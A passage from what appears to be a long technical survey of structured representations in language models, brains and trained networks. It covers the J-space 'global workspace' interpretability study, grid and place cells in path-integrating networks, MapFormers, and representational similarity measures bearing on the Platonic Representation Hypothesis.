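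In an additive code, the role-swap vector from object to subject is the same for every word. In the tensor-product example, it depends on the word, adding (4, 2) to the right column for "cats" and (2, 6) for "dogs". Since one name's role-swap vector also worked for other names, the vectors at individual names seem to be close to additive. McCoy's equation better describes cases where several pairs share a vector.

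### The J-space: words that a model could say

Most of what a language model represents never appears in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) separates the part that a model could put into words from the rest. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer, at that position and all later ones:

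$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts, so it captures what an activation tends to make the model output regardless of the current text. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output matrix $W_U$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The *J-space* consists of all positive combinations of a few of these directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

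Editing the lens directions changes what the model reports, as expected, since the lens selects them by their effect on words. It is more informative that editing them also changes reasoning the model does not write out. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of cases. They took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "spider" was probably not just a representation of the answer 8.

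A single edit, swapping "France" for "China", also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such edits worked less reliably in 192 tests with countries, months, animals and number words, where the expected answer came first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit.

### What the model can do without it

Information in the J-space can also guide a model's behaviour from outside it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

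An earlier Claude model used a curve in activation space to count characters and decide where to break a line. In Sonnet 4.5, no number words appeared in the J-space during this task, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, number words did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a quantity without representing it in words, and can put it into words when a task requires it.

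The researchers disabled the J-space more broadly by removing its ten most active directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Even the strongest version of this intervention hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment or grammar, and finding answers in a given passage. Accuracy on questions that required two steps of reasoning fell to almost zero. Analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of a smaller, intact model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

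Open trivia questions were among the tasks on which performance fell sharply, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the loss as one of higher-order thinking and lists simple factual recall among the abilities that remain. The contrast between reasoning and routine therefore does not fully separate tasks that need the J-space from those that do not, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will need it.

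The J-space also has a binding problem. When the lens lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it does not show how they are related, and the researchers suspect the model has further structure that a list of words misses. Role codes like those McCoy and Qin found might be part of it. An experiment could test this by applying a role-swap vector to the model's representations of two people and seeing whether the words in the J-space change when the model works out who is whose grandmother.

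### A neuroscientific reading

The researchers took the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that run unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared circuit they can all read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) while exchanging drafts with the Anthropic team. They call the finding a landmark because it gives the theory a mechanistic version that experiments can test. They add that the division between the J-space and automatic processing arose in training without anyone designing it.

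They also list differences between Claude and the human brain. Human working memory holds three or four items, far fewer than the 25 words in Claude's J-space, although many of those words may be aspects of one idea. Activity in the brain circulates and sustains itself, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Anthropic states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

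J-space activity is "spiky", meaning that most directions are nearly inactive and a few are strongly active. Dehaene and Naccache would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Spikiness alone is weak evidence of symbol-like structure, since any sparse code is spiky, including codes for graded properties such as shading in an image.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the input vector of a country's name with a weighted mixture of the vectors for two countries, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and varied the proportions in small steps. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Such mixtures don't occur in real text, so the test shows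 how the model responds to unnatural input. Still, the result is what one would expect if a graded code gives way to a choice between discrete alternatives.

### Where does pre-symbolic end?

The three properties of a symbol (discreteness, arbitrary form and recombination by rules) do not appear together in language models. The evidence is strongest for recombination, because the same role works with different names and an adjective can move from one noun to another. Discreteness appears in later layers for blended countries, and weekdays also behave like separate states. But nobody in these experiments moved a name halfway between two roles, which would test whether the roles themselves are discrete.

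Of the properties of symbols, arbitrary form fits these codes least well. Neighbouring squares in Othello-GPT have similar vectors, whereas the written labels of two squares need not resemble each other. The codes can therefore recombine like symbols while the distances between them still carry information, as in pre-symbolic codes. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, defend his 1988 position that networks approximate symbol systems but never become exact ones. Their edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, which fits this view, although imperfectly chosen roles would also lower the rate.

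The language models learned from text, which people had already divided into words and arranged by grammar. Othello-GPT and the small letter networks received no sentences, but their inputs were also discrete tokens. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic structure may emerge only because symbolic systems produced the training data. Networks trained without text have some components of symbolic structure. The voicing direction in speech networks combines with different consonants, and DINOv2 links patches of the same object, at least over short distances. Neither of these is a role that two items could exchange. A suitable test would use a video network and two scenes, one in which a ball hits a cube and one in which the cube hits the ball. If a role-swap vector taken from other objects made the ball and cube switch roles in the network's prediction, the network would have a code,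 learned without words, for who does what to whom.

The small transformers that Ferry and colleagues trained to fill in hidden cells on a board come closest to symbol-like structure. Some boards contained objects built from simpler ones, and the networks' codes seemed to reflect which parts belonged to which whole. However, the boards already consisted of discrete tokens, and the architecture kept each token's position in a separate channel, so the designers had built in the separation between an item's identity and its position.

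In a further experiment, a second network encoded each board as "words" from a limited list of learned vectors, and the first network reconstructed the board from those words alone. The words came to correspond almost one to one to features of the objects, and changing them steered the reconstruction. The researchers set the discrete format and the size of the list, but training determined the vectors and what each one stood for.

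## Place cells and grid cells in brains and in trained networks

Animals form structured codes without any text, and researchers have recorded their codes for space from individual cells. In rats, place cells in the hippocampus fire at particular locations, some of them at more than one. Grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at locations that form a triangular lattice.

When a rat enters another room, the pattern of active place cells changes unpredictably, while the locations where grid cells fire keep their positions relative to one another, according to the review *Grid cells and cortical representation* (2014). Place cells therefore identify a particular room, and grid cells provide something like a ruler that works in all of them. Researchers first found both in rats and later reported similar cells in mice, bats, monkeys and humans.

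Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, describe further details that a good model should reproduce. Grid cells come in groups called modules. All cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. Place cells are less regular, with firing fields that vary in size and cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards.

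A common view is that grid cells serve *path integration*, tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that has walked three metres east and four metres north from its nest can work out that the nest is five metres away, even in the dark.

### A sixfold signal in the human brain

Recording single neurons in people requires electrodes inside the skull, so most evidence about human grid cells comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. Doeller, Barry and Burgess worked out what grid cells might look like at that scale. In rats, they found that grid cells with a preferred direction of movement prefer directions along the lattice's axes. A triangular lattice has three axes, and an animal can follow each of them both ways, which gives six preferred directions at intervals of 60°. The signal during movement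 in direction $\theta$ should therefore follow

$$y(\theta) = b + a\cos\big(6(\theta - \varphi)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the orientation of the lattice. If $\varphi$ is 10°, the signal peaks at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and dips at 40° and 100°.

Researchers don't know $\varphi$ in advance, and even pure noise will look slightly sixfold for some value of it, so they estimate $\varphi$ from part of the data and test it on the rest. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* used three of four scanning runs for the estimate and the fourth for the test.

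Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for the same signal in an abstract space whose two dimensions were the lengths of a bird's neck and legs. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task. Participants first learned which Christmas symbols belonged to which bird shapes. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would have reached. The ratio of the changes in neck and leg length gave the direction of travel, and the fMRI signal varied with that direction in the sixfold pattern. Bownds (2016) lists the entorhinal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, among the areas that showed this pattern.

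*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) used a space of emotions with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activating it is). Eighteen participants saw one facial expression turn into another, or read two phrases in a row, and judged whether valence or arousal had changed. If a grid-like code represents this space, two changes whose directions differ by a multiple of 60° should produce similar patterns of activity when both lie along the lattice.

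In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the average correlation between patterns was 0.0801 for pairs of aligned changes and 0.0729 for pairs with one change 30° off. The difference is tiny but fairly consistent across participants, and the researchers found no such effect for three-, four-, five-, seven- or eightfold symmetry. An orientation estimated from phrases also applied to faces, and vice versa. When they derived the space from ratings of emotion categories instead, the transfer from faces to phrases disappeared.

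Ma and Kragel found no sixfold signal in the entorhinal cortex, where the recordings were poorer. In the prefrontal cortex, the signal's strength had no clear relation to participants' choices, but a separate signal for the distance between two emotions did predict them. The grid-like pattern may therefore be present without guiding the judgements in this task. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) also report a mismatch between a grid-like signal and behaviour. When all the targets in a task rotated together, participants adapted quickly, but the grid-like signal in the parietal cortex rotated later.

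### From a blood-oxygen signal to cells

A sixfold signal is evidence that activity summed over many neurons depends on direction in a sixfold way. It does not identify the neurons responsible. Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three ways in which grid cells could produce it:

- **Direction tuning.** Some grid cells fire more when the animal heads along a lattice axis. In the simulations, this gave a clear sixfold signal for every kind of route, provided the tuning was narrow and well aligned.
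- **Fatigue.** Movement along an axis activates fewer cells, but each of them more often. If cells respond less when they fire repeatedly, the total drops in the six aligned directions.
- **Clustering.** Neighbouring grid cells tend to fire at neighbouring locations, so a small block of tissue might contain an uneven sample of the lattice. The total would then depend on direction, but also on where the movement starts.

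Khalid and colleagues consider direction tuning the best explanation. Data from real cells do not clearly support clustering and are not enough to show whether fatigue contributes. The clustering and fatigue explanations also depend strongly on the routes people take.

The favoured explanation is harder to apply to concepts. It would require cells that fire in a lattice over bird shapes and are also tuned to a direction of change, such as towards longer legs and a shorter neck. Ma and Kragel say that single-neuron recordings are needed to show whether individual cells in the prefrontal cortex fire periodically across the space of emotions. Until then, "grid-like code" accurately describes the fMRI pattern but remains a hypothesis about the cells.

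### Networks trained to report their position

Researchers can inspect every unit in an artificial network, and might learn from such networks why a navigating system has grid cells. Cueva and Wei (2018), Banino and colleagues (2018) and Sorscher and colleagues (in several papers from 2019 onwards) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next, to do path integration. The networks received a simulated animal's velocity and had to output its position. All three groups reported units with grid-like firing and presented them as a result of learning to path-integrate.

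The researchers supplied the position as the target, so these networks are not self-supervised. Cueva and Wei used plain coordinates as the target. Banino and colleagues used the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped field. Sorscher and colleagues also used simulated place cells, but surrounded each field with a ring where the cell's activity drops below its resting level.

To find out how much these choices mattered, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks. They varied the architecture, the nonlinear function, the optimiser, the initial weights, the loss and the form of the targets, and concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score, a measure of sixfold symmetry in its firing map, above 0.8. Most networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 cm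 in an arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed grid-like units, and the targets largely determined which ones did:

| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Bell-shaped fields | None beyond what smoothed noise produces |
| Narrow bump minus a broad one of equal height | None |
| Narrow bump minus a broad one of equal total weight | Often, at suitable widths |

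The last two rows differ in a detail that the original papers did not mention. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the papers by Sorscher's group described bumps of equal height, but the group's code used a formula that gives them equal total weight.

### Why the shape of the target matters

The statistics of the targets explain the results in the table. If every simulated place cell has the same field and the fields cover the floor evenly, the correlation between two locations depends only on the distance and direction between them. The natural components of the code are then waves, and training favours the strongest ones. The same is true of the months of the year, which have the same kind of symmetry in text.

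For a narrow bump of width $\sigma$ minus a bump $s$ times as wide with the same total weight, the strength of a wave with wavelength $2\pi/k$ is

$$S(k) = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-s^2\sigma^2k^2/2} .$$

The two terms cancel at $k = 0$, which represents uniform activity over the whole floor. For $s = 2$, the strength peaks at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma$. With $\sigma = 12$ cm, one of the best settings that Schaeffer and colleagues found, this wavelength is about 78 cm. Three such waves at angles of 60° add up to a triangular lattice. A simple bell-shaped field has only the first term, which is largest at $k = 0$, so no wavelength stands out.

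The targets therefore determine the grid's spacing before training starts. In experiments, the spacing grew with $\sigma$, and nearly every network had a single module because its targets favoured a single wavelength. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several fields each and a range of widths, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

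A network trained on the right kind of target can still fail to form a lattice. In a search through 1,086 runs with bumps of adjustable height, one run matched the results of the equal-weight formula, but two runs with the same settings and different random seeds did not.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher's group published a reply, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher's group took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and said that its "unified theory" had already explained which targets produce grids. The group also argued that bell-shaped targets can produce lattices with the right settings, released code to demonstrate this, and reported that the equal-weight targets work reliably when their width varies.

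The rejoinder argues that every network needs some tuning, and that the problem is how researchers chose the targets. It accepts much of the theory's mathematics but says the theory describes waves in the targets. Sorscher's group had themselves obtained grid-like units from simple autoencoders trained on the same targets, with no velocity input and therefore no path integration.

The disagreement about bell-shaped targets centred on the new code, which used a more elaborate network. A separate layer after the recurrent one randomly switched off half its units during training. This network produced square lattices, which disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser, although the network still tracked its position well. The tests in the reply used target widths from 11 to 13 cm. Across widths from 8 to 20 cm, grids appeared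 at some values but not at others, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

Both groups agree that the targets' wave content matters, but they disagree about whether this explains anything about brains. If real place cells had uniform fields with inhibitory surrounds, the lattice that emerges from path integration with such cells would be informative. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that recorded place cells do not look like this. They also point out that such targets do not improve path integration, so the task gives no reason to choose them. On the evidence they present, these networks do not show that path integration by itself leads to grid cells.

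### A map from predicting the next image

A self-supervised network has to learn about space from its observations. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) had an agent walk through a 40-by-65-unit landscape in the video game Minecraft, with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. They trained a network to predict the next image from those the agent had seen so far, without giving it coordinates or a record of the agent's movements.

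Position is useful for this task. Leaving out the direction in which the agent is looking, one can write the probability of the next image $I_{k+1}$ as a sum over possible paths $x_0, \dots, x_{k+1}$:

$$P(I_{k+1} \mid I_{0 \dots k}) = \sum_{\text{paths}} P(x_{0 \dots k} \mid I_{0 \dots k})\; P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k)\; P(I_{k+1} \mid x_{k+1}) .$$

The three factors describe where the agent has probably been, where it will probably go next, and what that place looks like. A network could predict images this way, but the formula does not require it.

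After training, a nonlinear probe on the predictive network's code located the agent with an average error of 5.0 units, and 80% of its errors were below 7.3 units. For comparison, Gornet and Thomson trained an autoencoder to compress and restore single images from the same walks. With the autoencoder's code, 80% of errors were below 13.1 units. Distances in the predictive network's code also carried more information about distances on the ground (0.63 bits, against 0.23 for the autoencoder).

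A second environment contained two places that looked the same. It was a circular corridor with five rooms, two of them identical and red. The autoencoder received one image at a time, so it could not distinguish the two red rooms. The predictive network received a whole sequence of images and distinguished the rooms by what had come before. Because the networks received different inputs, this comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction. An autoencoder for sequences would be a fairer control.

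The predictive network also had units resembling place cells. Gornet and Thomson called a unit active when its value was in the top tenth of its own values. The average unit was active in about 10% of the landscape, largely because of this threshold. It is more informative that a unit's active locations lay close together and mostly stayed the same after the researchers moved the trees. A linear probe could use the difference between the sets of active units at two places to estimate the direction from one to the other, with an average error of 31°.

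### Grid and place cells from one objective

Wang, Morris and colleagues obtained both grid cells and place cells from prediction alone in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (May 2026). Their recurrent network has 2,048 units, half of which receive input: a noisy list of sensory values with some entries hidden, the simulated animal's speed, and how far it has turned. The network has to predict the next complete list of sensory values, which includes no positions or place-cell activity.

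In the main run, the researchers counted 307 place-like units, and 58 grid-like units mostly among those without direct input. Both types also appeared in networks without any motion signal, which can infer movement from the changing observations. Two other conditions were essential for the grids:

| Change to the network | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Each unit may both excite and inhibit others | 3 |
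| Each unit may learn a constant offset to its activity | 0 |

The model enforces Dale's law, the regularity that real neurons generally either excite or inhibit their targets. Its units have no offsets for a similar reason, since an offset can let a unit keep its activity down without inhibition from other units.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the objective poses two problems, which favour different codes. Filling in hidden values means pulling a corrupted observation back to the nearest possible one, which favours units with a local response, like place cells. Predicting the effect of a movement means shifting the internal state along the space of possible observations, which suits a grid code. Grids formed more readily with a lot of noise and failed to form when most of the input was hidden, while place-like units appeared in nearly all of 1,000 configurations.

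The model reproduced some properties of real cells without further adjustment. Place-like units appeared before grid-like ones, as in young rats. When the simulated animal had to run through a maze of parallel corridors, the lattice broke into separate pieces, then gradually recovered when the animal returned to the open floor. When the researchers removed a wall between two rooms, two lattices merged into one after further training.

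The result is less secure for grid cells than for place cells. Ten runs with different seeds produced an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, compared with 299 ± 5 place-like units. Units needed a grid score of at least 0.3 to count as grid-like, or 0.1 in the survey of 1,000 configurations, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues required 0.8. If the scores are comparable, many of these units would not have counted in the earlier study. The network also forms only one module.

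Wang and colleagues generated the sensory values so that nearby locations give similar observations. This assumption is mild and realistic, but it determines how correlations between observations fall off with distance. In the earlier networks, such correlations determined whether a lattice formed, so the sensory values deserve the same scrutiny as the simulated place cells. Varying the correlations, or using camera images, would show how much the grids depend on them.

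### Place-like units without navigation

Luo, Mok and Love (2024) raise a different challenge, about place cells, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. They took networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs, along with copies that had random weights, and showed them views of a simulated laboratory from 289 locations, in 24 directions at each. In both trained and untrained networks, linear probes recovered the location, the viewing direction and the distance to the nearest wall much better than guessing, even at locations left out of the probes' training.

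Many units also met standard criteria for place cells, border cells (which respond near walls) or head-direction cells. Luo and colleagues removed the units that scored highest on these criteria and retrained the probes. Accuracy hardly changed, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy more, but the probes could still decode location. Luo and colleagues conclude that such cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no special role in representing space.

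Part of the result arises because views from neighbouring spots look alike. Even random layers preserve much of that similarity, so some units will respond mainly in one part of the room. An earlier model, described in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* (Mok and Love, 2019), also suggests that place-like codes need no mechanism specific to space. Mok and Love applied a general concept-learning algorithm, based on clustering, to navigation and obtained place- and grid-like codes because the inputs covered the space fairly evenly.

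The journal eLife called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The three reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raise several objections:

- The study reports no grid cells, the type that is hardest to explain by what a place looks like.
- Most of the place-like units also depend on the viewing direction. Units that respond to a place from every direction are a small minority, unlike in the hippocampus.
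- Real spatial cells keep working in the dark, when a network driven by images would have nothing to go on.
- Reading a location from thousands of units is an easy test. A stronger one would remove the place-like units from a network while it navigates.

One reviewer adds that the evidence for real place cells also includes experiments in which manipulating them changes the animal's behaviour. Luo and colleagues replied that they offer a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain, so their networks need not reproduce every finding. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. Because the networks never use location for anything, the removal test can show that the information is spread widely, but not what a navigating system would lose.

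### Separating structure from content

Neither kind of cell alone explains how an animal can use experience from one room in the next. Whittington and colleagues (2019) proposed a mechanism in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a recurrent network that keeps the layout of an environment apart from the things in it. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) summarise it in *MapFormers*, their November paper on a successor. The network goes through three steps:

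1. Each action $a$ has a matrix $W_a$. Taking the action multiplies the position code by it, so that $p_{t+1} = W_a\,p_t$.
2. A memory stores what the network observes together with the current position code.
3. When a series of actions leads back to an earlier position code, the memory returns what was there.

The actions combine in the same way wherever the network is. Going up, right, right and down leads to the same place as going right twice, whether the place contains a tree or a chair. In a new environment, the network needs new memories but can keep its matrices. Similarly, grid cells keep their relations to one another from room to room, while place cells do not. The same scheme works for family trees, with relations such as "mother of" as the actions. Large language models seem to do this only in part, since they mostly store pairwise links and combine them when asked.

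A transformer normally labels each token with its place in the sequence, and attention uses these labels to retrieve earlier tokens. Whittington and colleagues later showed that a transformer works like the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine if the labels instead give positions on a map and each action updates them through matrix multiplication. Multiplying the matrices one after another is slow for long sequences, and the designers had to specify the actions.

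A MapFormer removes both restrictions for simple maps. It learns to assign every token $s$ an amount of movement $\Delta_s$, and represents the position by rotations through the angle

$$\theta_t = \omega \sum_{s \le t} \Delta_s ,$$

where $\omega$ is a learned speed. Rotations in a plane can be added in any order, so the network can compute all the positions in parallel. If "right" turns the code by 30° and "left" by −30°, then right, right, left gives 30°. Several pairs of units rotate at different speeds, which provides both coarse and fine scales. An attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar rotation to compare the length of a line with its limit.

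Rambaud and colleagues tested this on a grid of squares with random objects. The network received a sequence of actions and objects as arbitrary tokens, without being told which were which, and had to predict the next token. They scored only the objects at squares it had already visited. Training used grids 64 squares wide, and the harder test used grids 128 squares wide, with twice as many steps and fewer objects:

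| Network | Familiar sizes | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, four layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, one dimension of movement | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer, two dimensions of movement | 100% | 99% |

The successful networks learned movements close to zero for objects and opposite movements for opposite actions. They had thus learned which tokens were actions without labels identifying them. The failure with one dimension confirms that success depends on the movement code.

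But the designers built in both the rotations and the split between position and content, so the result shows that the split is useful, not that it emerges in training. Family trees are also harder than grids because the order of steps matters. For example, a mother's brother is a different relative from a brother's mother. MapFormers can learn such maps, but they lose parallel computation when they do. On ordinary text, a MapFormer predicted tokens slightly better than a standard transformer but showed no clear gain on a test of grammar.

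### Which likenesses survive

The similarity between brains and trained networks holds up best against the criticism when whole populations of units are compared. Gornet and Thomson's network distinguished two rooms that look the same, which no network that processes one image at a time can do, however many place-like units it has. Arranging places by how they connect rather than how they look is also closer to the meaning of "cognitive map" than a single unit's response to one location.

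Units that respond locally do resemble place cells, but they are weak evidence of a map because untrained networks have them too. Lattice responses, like those of grid cells, are rarer and so are stronger evidence. In networks trained on simulated place cells, however, the lattices largely reflect the training targets. That objection doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues' lattices, and the conditions that produce them at least correspond to known properties of neurons. Still, a single module with a variable number of cells only partly matches the grid cells in brains.

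Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this pattern is to be expected. A hard task may force any system to represent a variable such as position, but thousands of units can encode two coordinates in many ways. The brain's encoding depends on energy, cell numbers and evolution, while a network's depends on its loss and training. The identifiability theorems allow similar variation, since rotating a code preserves its variables but changes how they are spread across units.

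This freedom also complicates attempts to compare networks with brains by regression. One group predicted the activity of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex from path-integrating networks almost as well as from other mice. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues trained the same architectures, they found few grid cells and only one module. They suspect that the score partly rewards variety. If $\lambda_r$ is the variance of a network's activity along its $r$-th main direction, the effective number of dimensions is

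$$\frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2} ,$$

which equals three when the activity varies equally in three directions. Networks with more dimensions predicted the mouse cells better. The correlation is preliminary, as they say themselves, but a regression with more varied ingredients can fit more kinds of cell, whether or not the network works like the brain.

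## Similarity between networks and with the visual cortex

Regression and other measures of similarity can give different results for the same two codes. The units of two layers rarely correspond one to one. One layer may have 768 units and the other 1,024, and even the codes from two runs of the same network can differ by a rotation. Most measures therefore compare how the two codes arrange the same inputs, without matching individual units.

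### Four measures

Suppose network A turns $n$ pictures into the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and network B turns them into $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, lists how dissimilar each pair of pictures is within each network. The dissimilarity $D_{ij}$ can be the distance between the two vectors, or one minus their correlation. RSA is the correlation between the two lists:

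$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij}\big) .$$

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses dot products instead. Its linear form computes $K^A_{ij} = x_i^{\top}x_j$ for A and the corresponding table for B, then shifts each table so that every row and column averages zero. With bars for the shifted tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} \bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (\bar K^B_{ij})^2}} ,$$

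which equals 1 if the two tables are the same up to scale.

*Shared nearest neighbours* ignores the size of the distances. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$ in network A, the score is the average overlap between the two networks' sets:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\big| .$$

An *encoding model* predicts brain responses from a network's activations. Each row of $X$ holds the activations for one picture, and each row of $Y$ holds the brain's responses to it, for instance one number per voxel (a small block of tissue in a scan). Fitting chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

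$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures. Unlike the other three measures, an encoding model works in one direction only, and $W$ may stretch, shrink or discard any part of the network's code.

The measures can disagree about as few as three pictures. Let both networks place a dog, a wolf and a teapot on a straight line in that order, with these distances:

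| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 9 |
| Wolf and teapot | 10 | 10 |
| Dog and teapot | 11 | 19 |

In both networks, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and the teapot's nearest neighbour is the wolf, so the neighbour score with $k = 1$ is 1. But the wolf is very close to the dog in A and nearly halfway from the dog to the teapot in B. RSA on these distances is 0.65, and CKA is 0.84.

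The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because each picture has only two possible neighbours and unrelated networks would agree half the time. With $k$ nearest neighbours and $n$ pictures, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They gave pictures to image networks and the matching captions to language models. In more capable language models, a caption's nearest neighbours more often matched the nearest neighbours of its picture in the image networks. If the hypothesis is right, the form of a concept-like code depends much more on the world than on the network. Natural latents give a theoretical reason to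 expect some sharing, but only between models that account for everything their observations have in common.

Larger networks can also score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, because CKA between two unrelated random codes is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of pictures. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

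Their correction shuffles the captions, so that no picture has its own caption, and repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

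Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. Other global measures similarly lost their trend, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks placed the same pictures close together but did not match in how close they placed them. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

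### What exactly converges?

That comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour scores are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using a global measure that ignores distances. The *minimum spanning tree* of a set of pictures is the shortest set of links that connects them all, and the measure is how many links the trees of two networks share. After calibration, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally grew with network size, much as the overlap of neighbours did.

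They then made both scores depend on distance as well. Each shared link received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log \tilde D^A - \log \tilde D^B \rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde D$ is the link's length relative to the other distances in the same network and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. With $\tau = 0.1$, a mismatch of 10% in length leaves a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. At $\tau = 0.01$, each kept about 6%. A stricter rule must lower the scores, so the drop alone proves little. It is more telling that the growth with network size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

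*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) disputes parts of both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each picture to its nearest neighbour. In the example with the dog, the wolf and the teapot, the tree has no other links. In the real networks, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links overlapped more than chance would predict, but with no established trend in network size. The tree score is therefore mostly a local measure and weak evidence for global convergence.

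They also argue that the calibration itself can remove the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA grows with a layer's effective number of dimensions, so the threshold for a search over layers follows whichever layers have the highest chance level, even if the best match occurs elsewhere. In four families of language models, calibration had very different effects on the correlation between CKA and model size:

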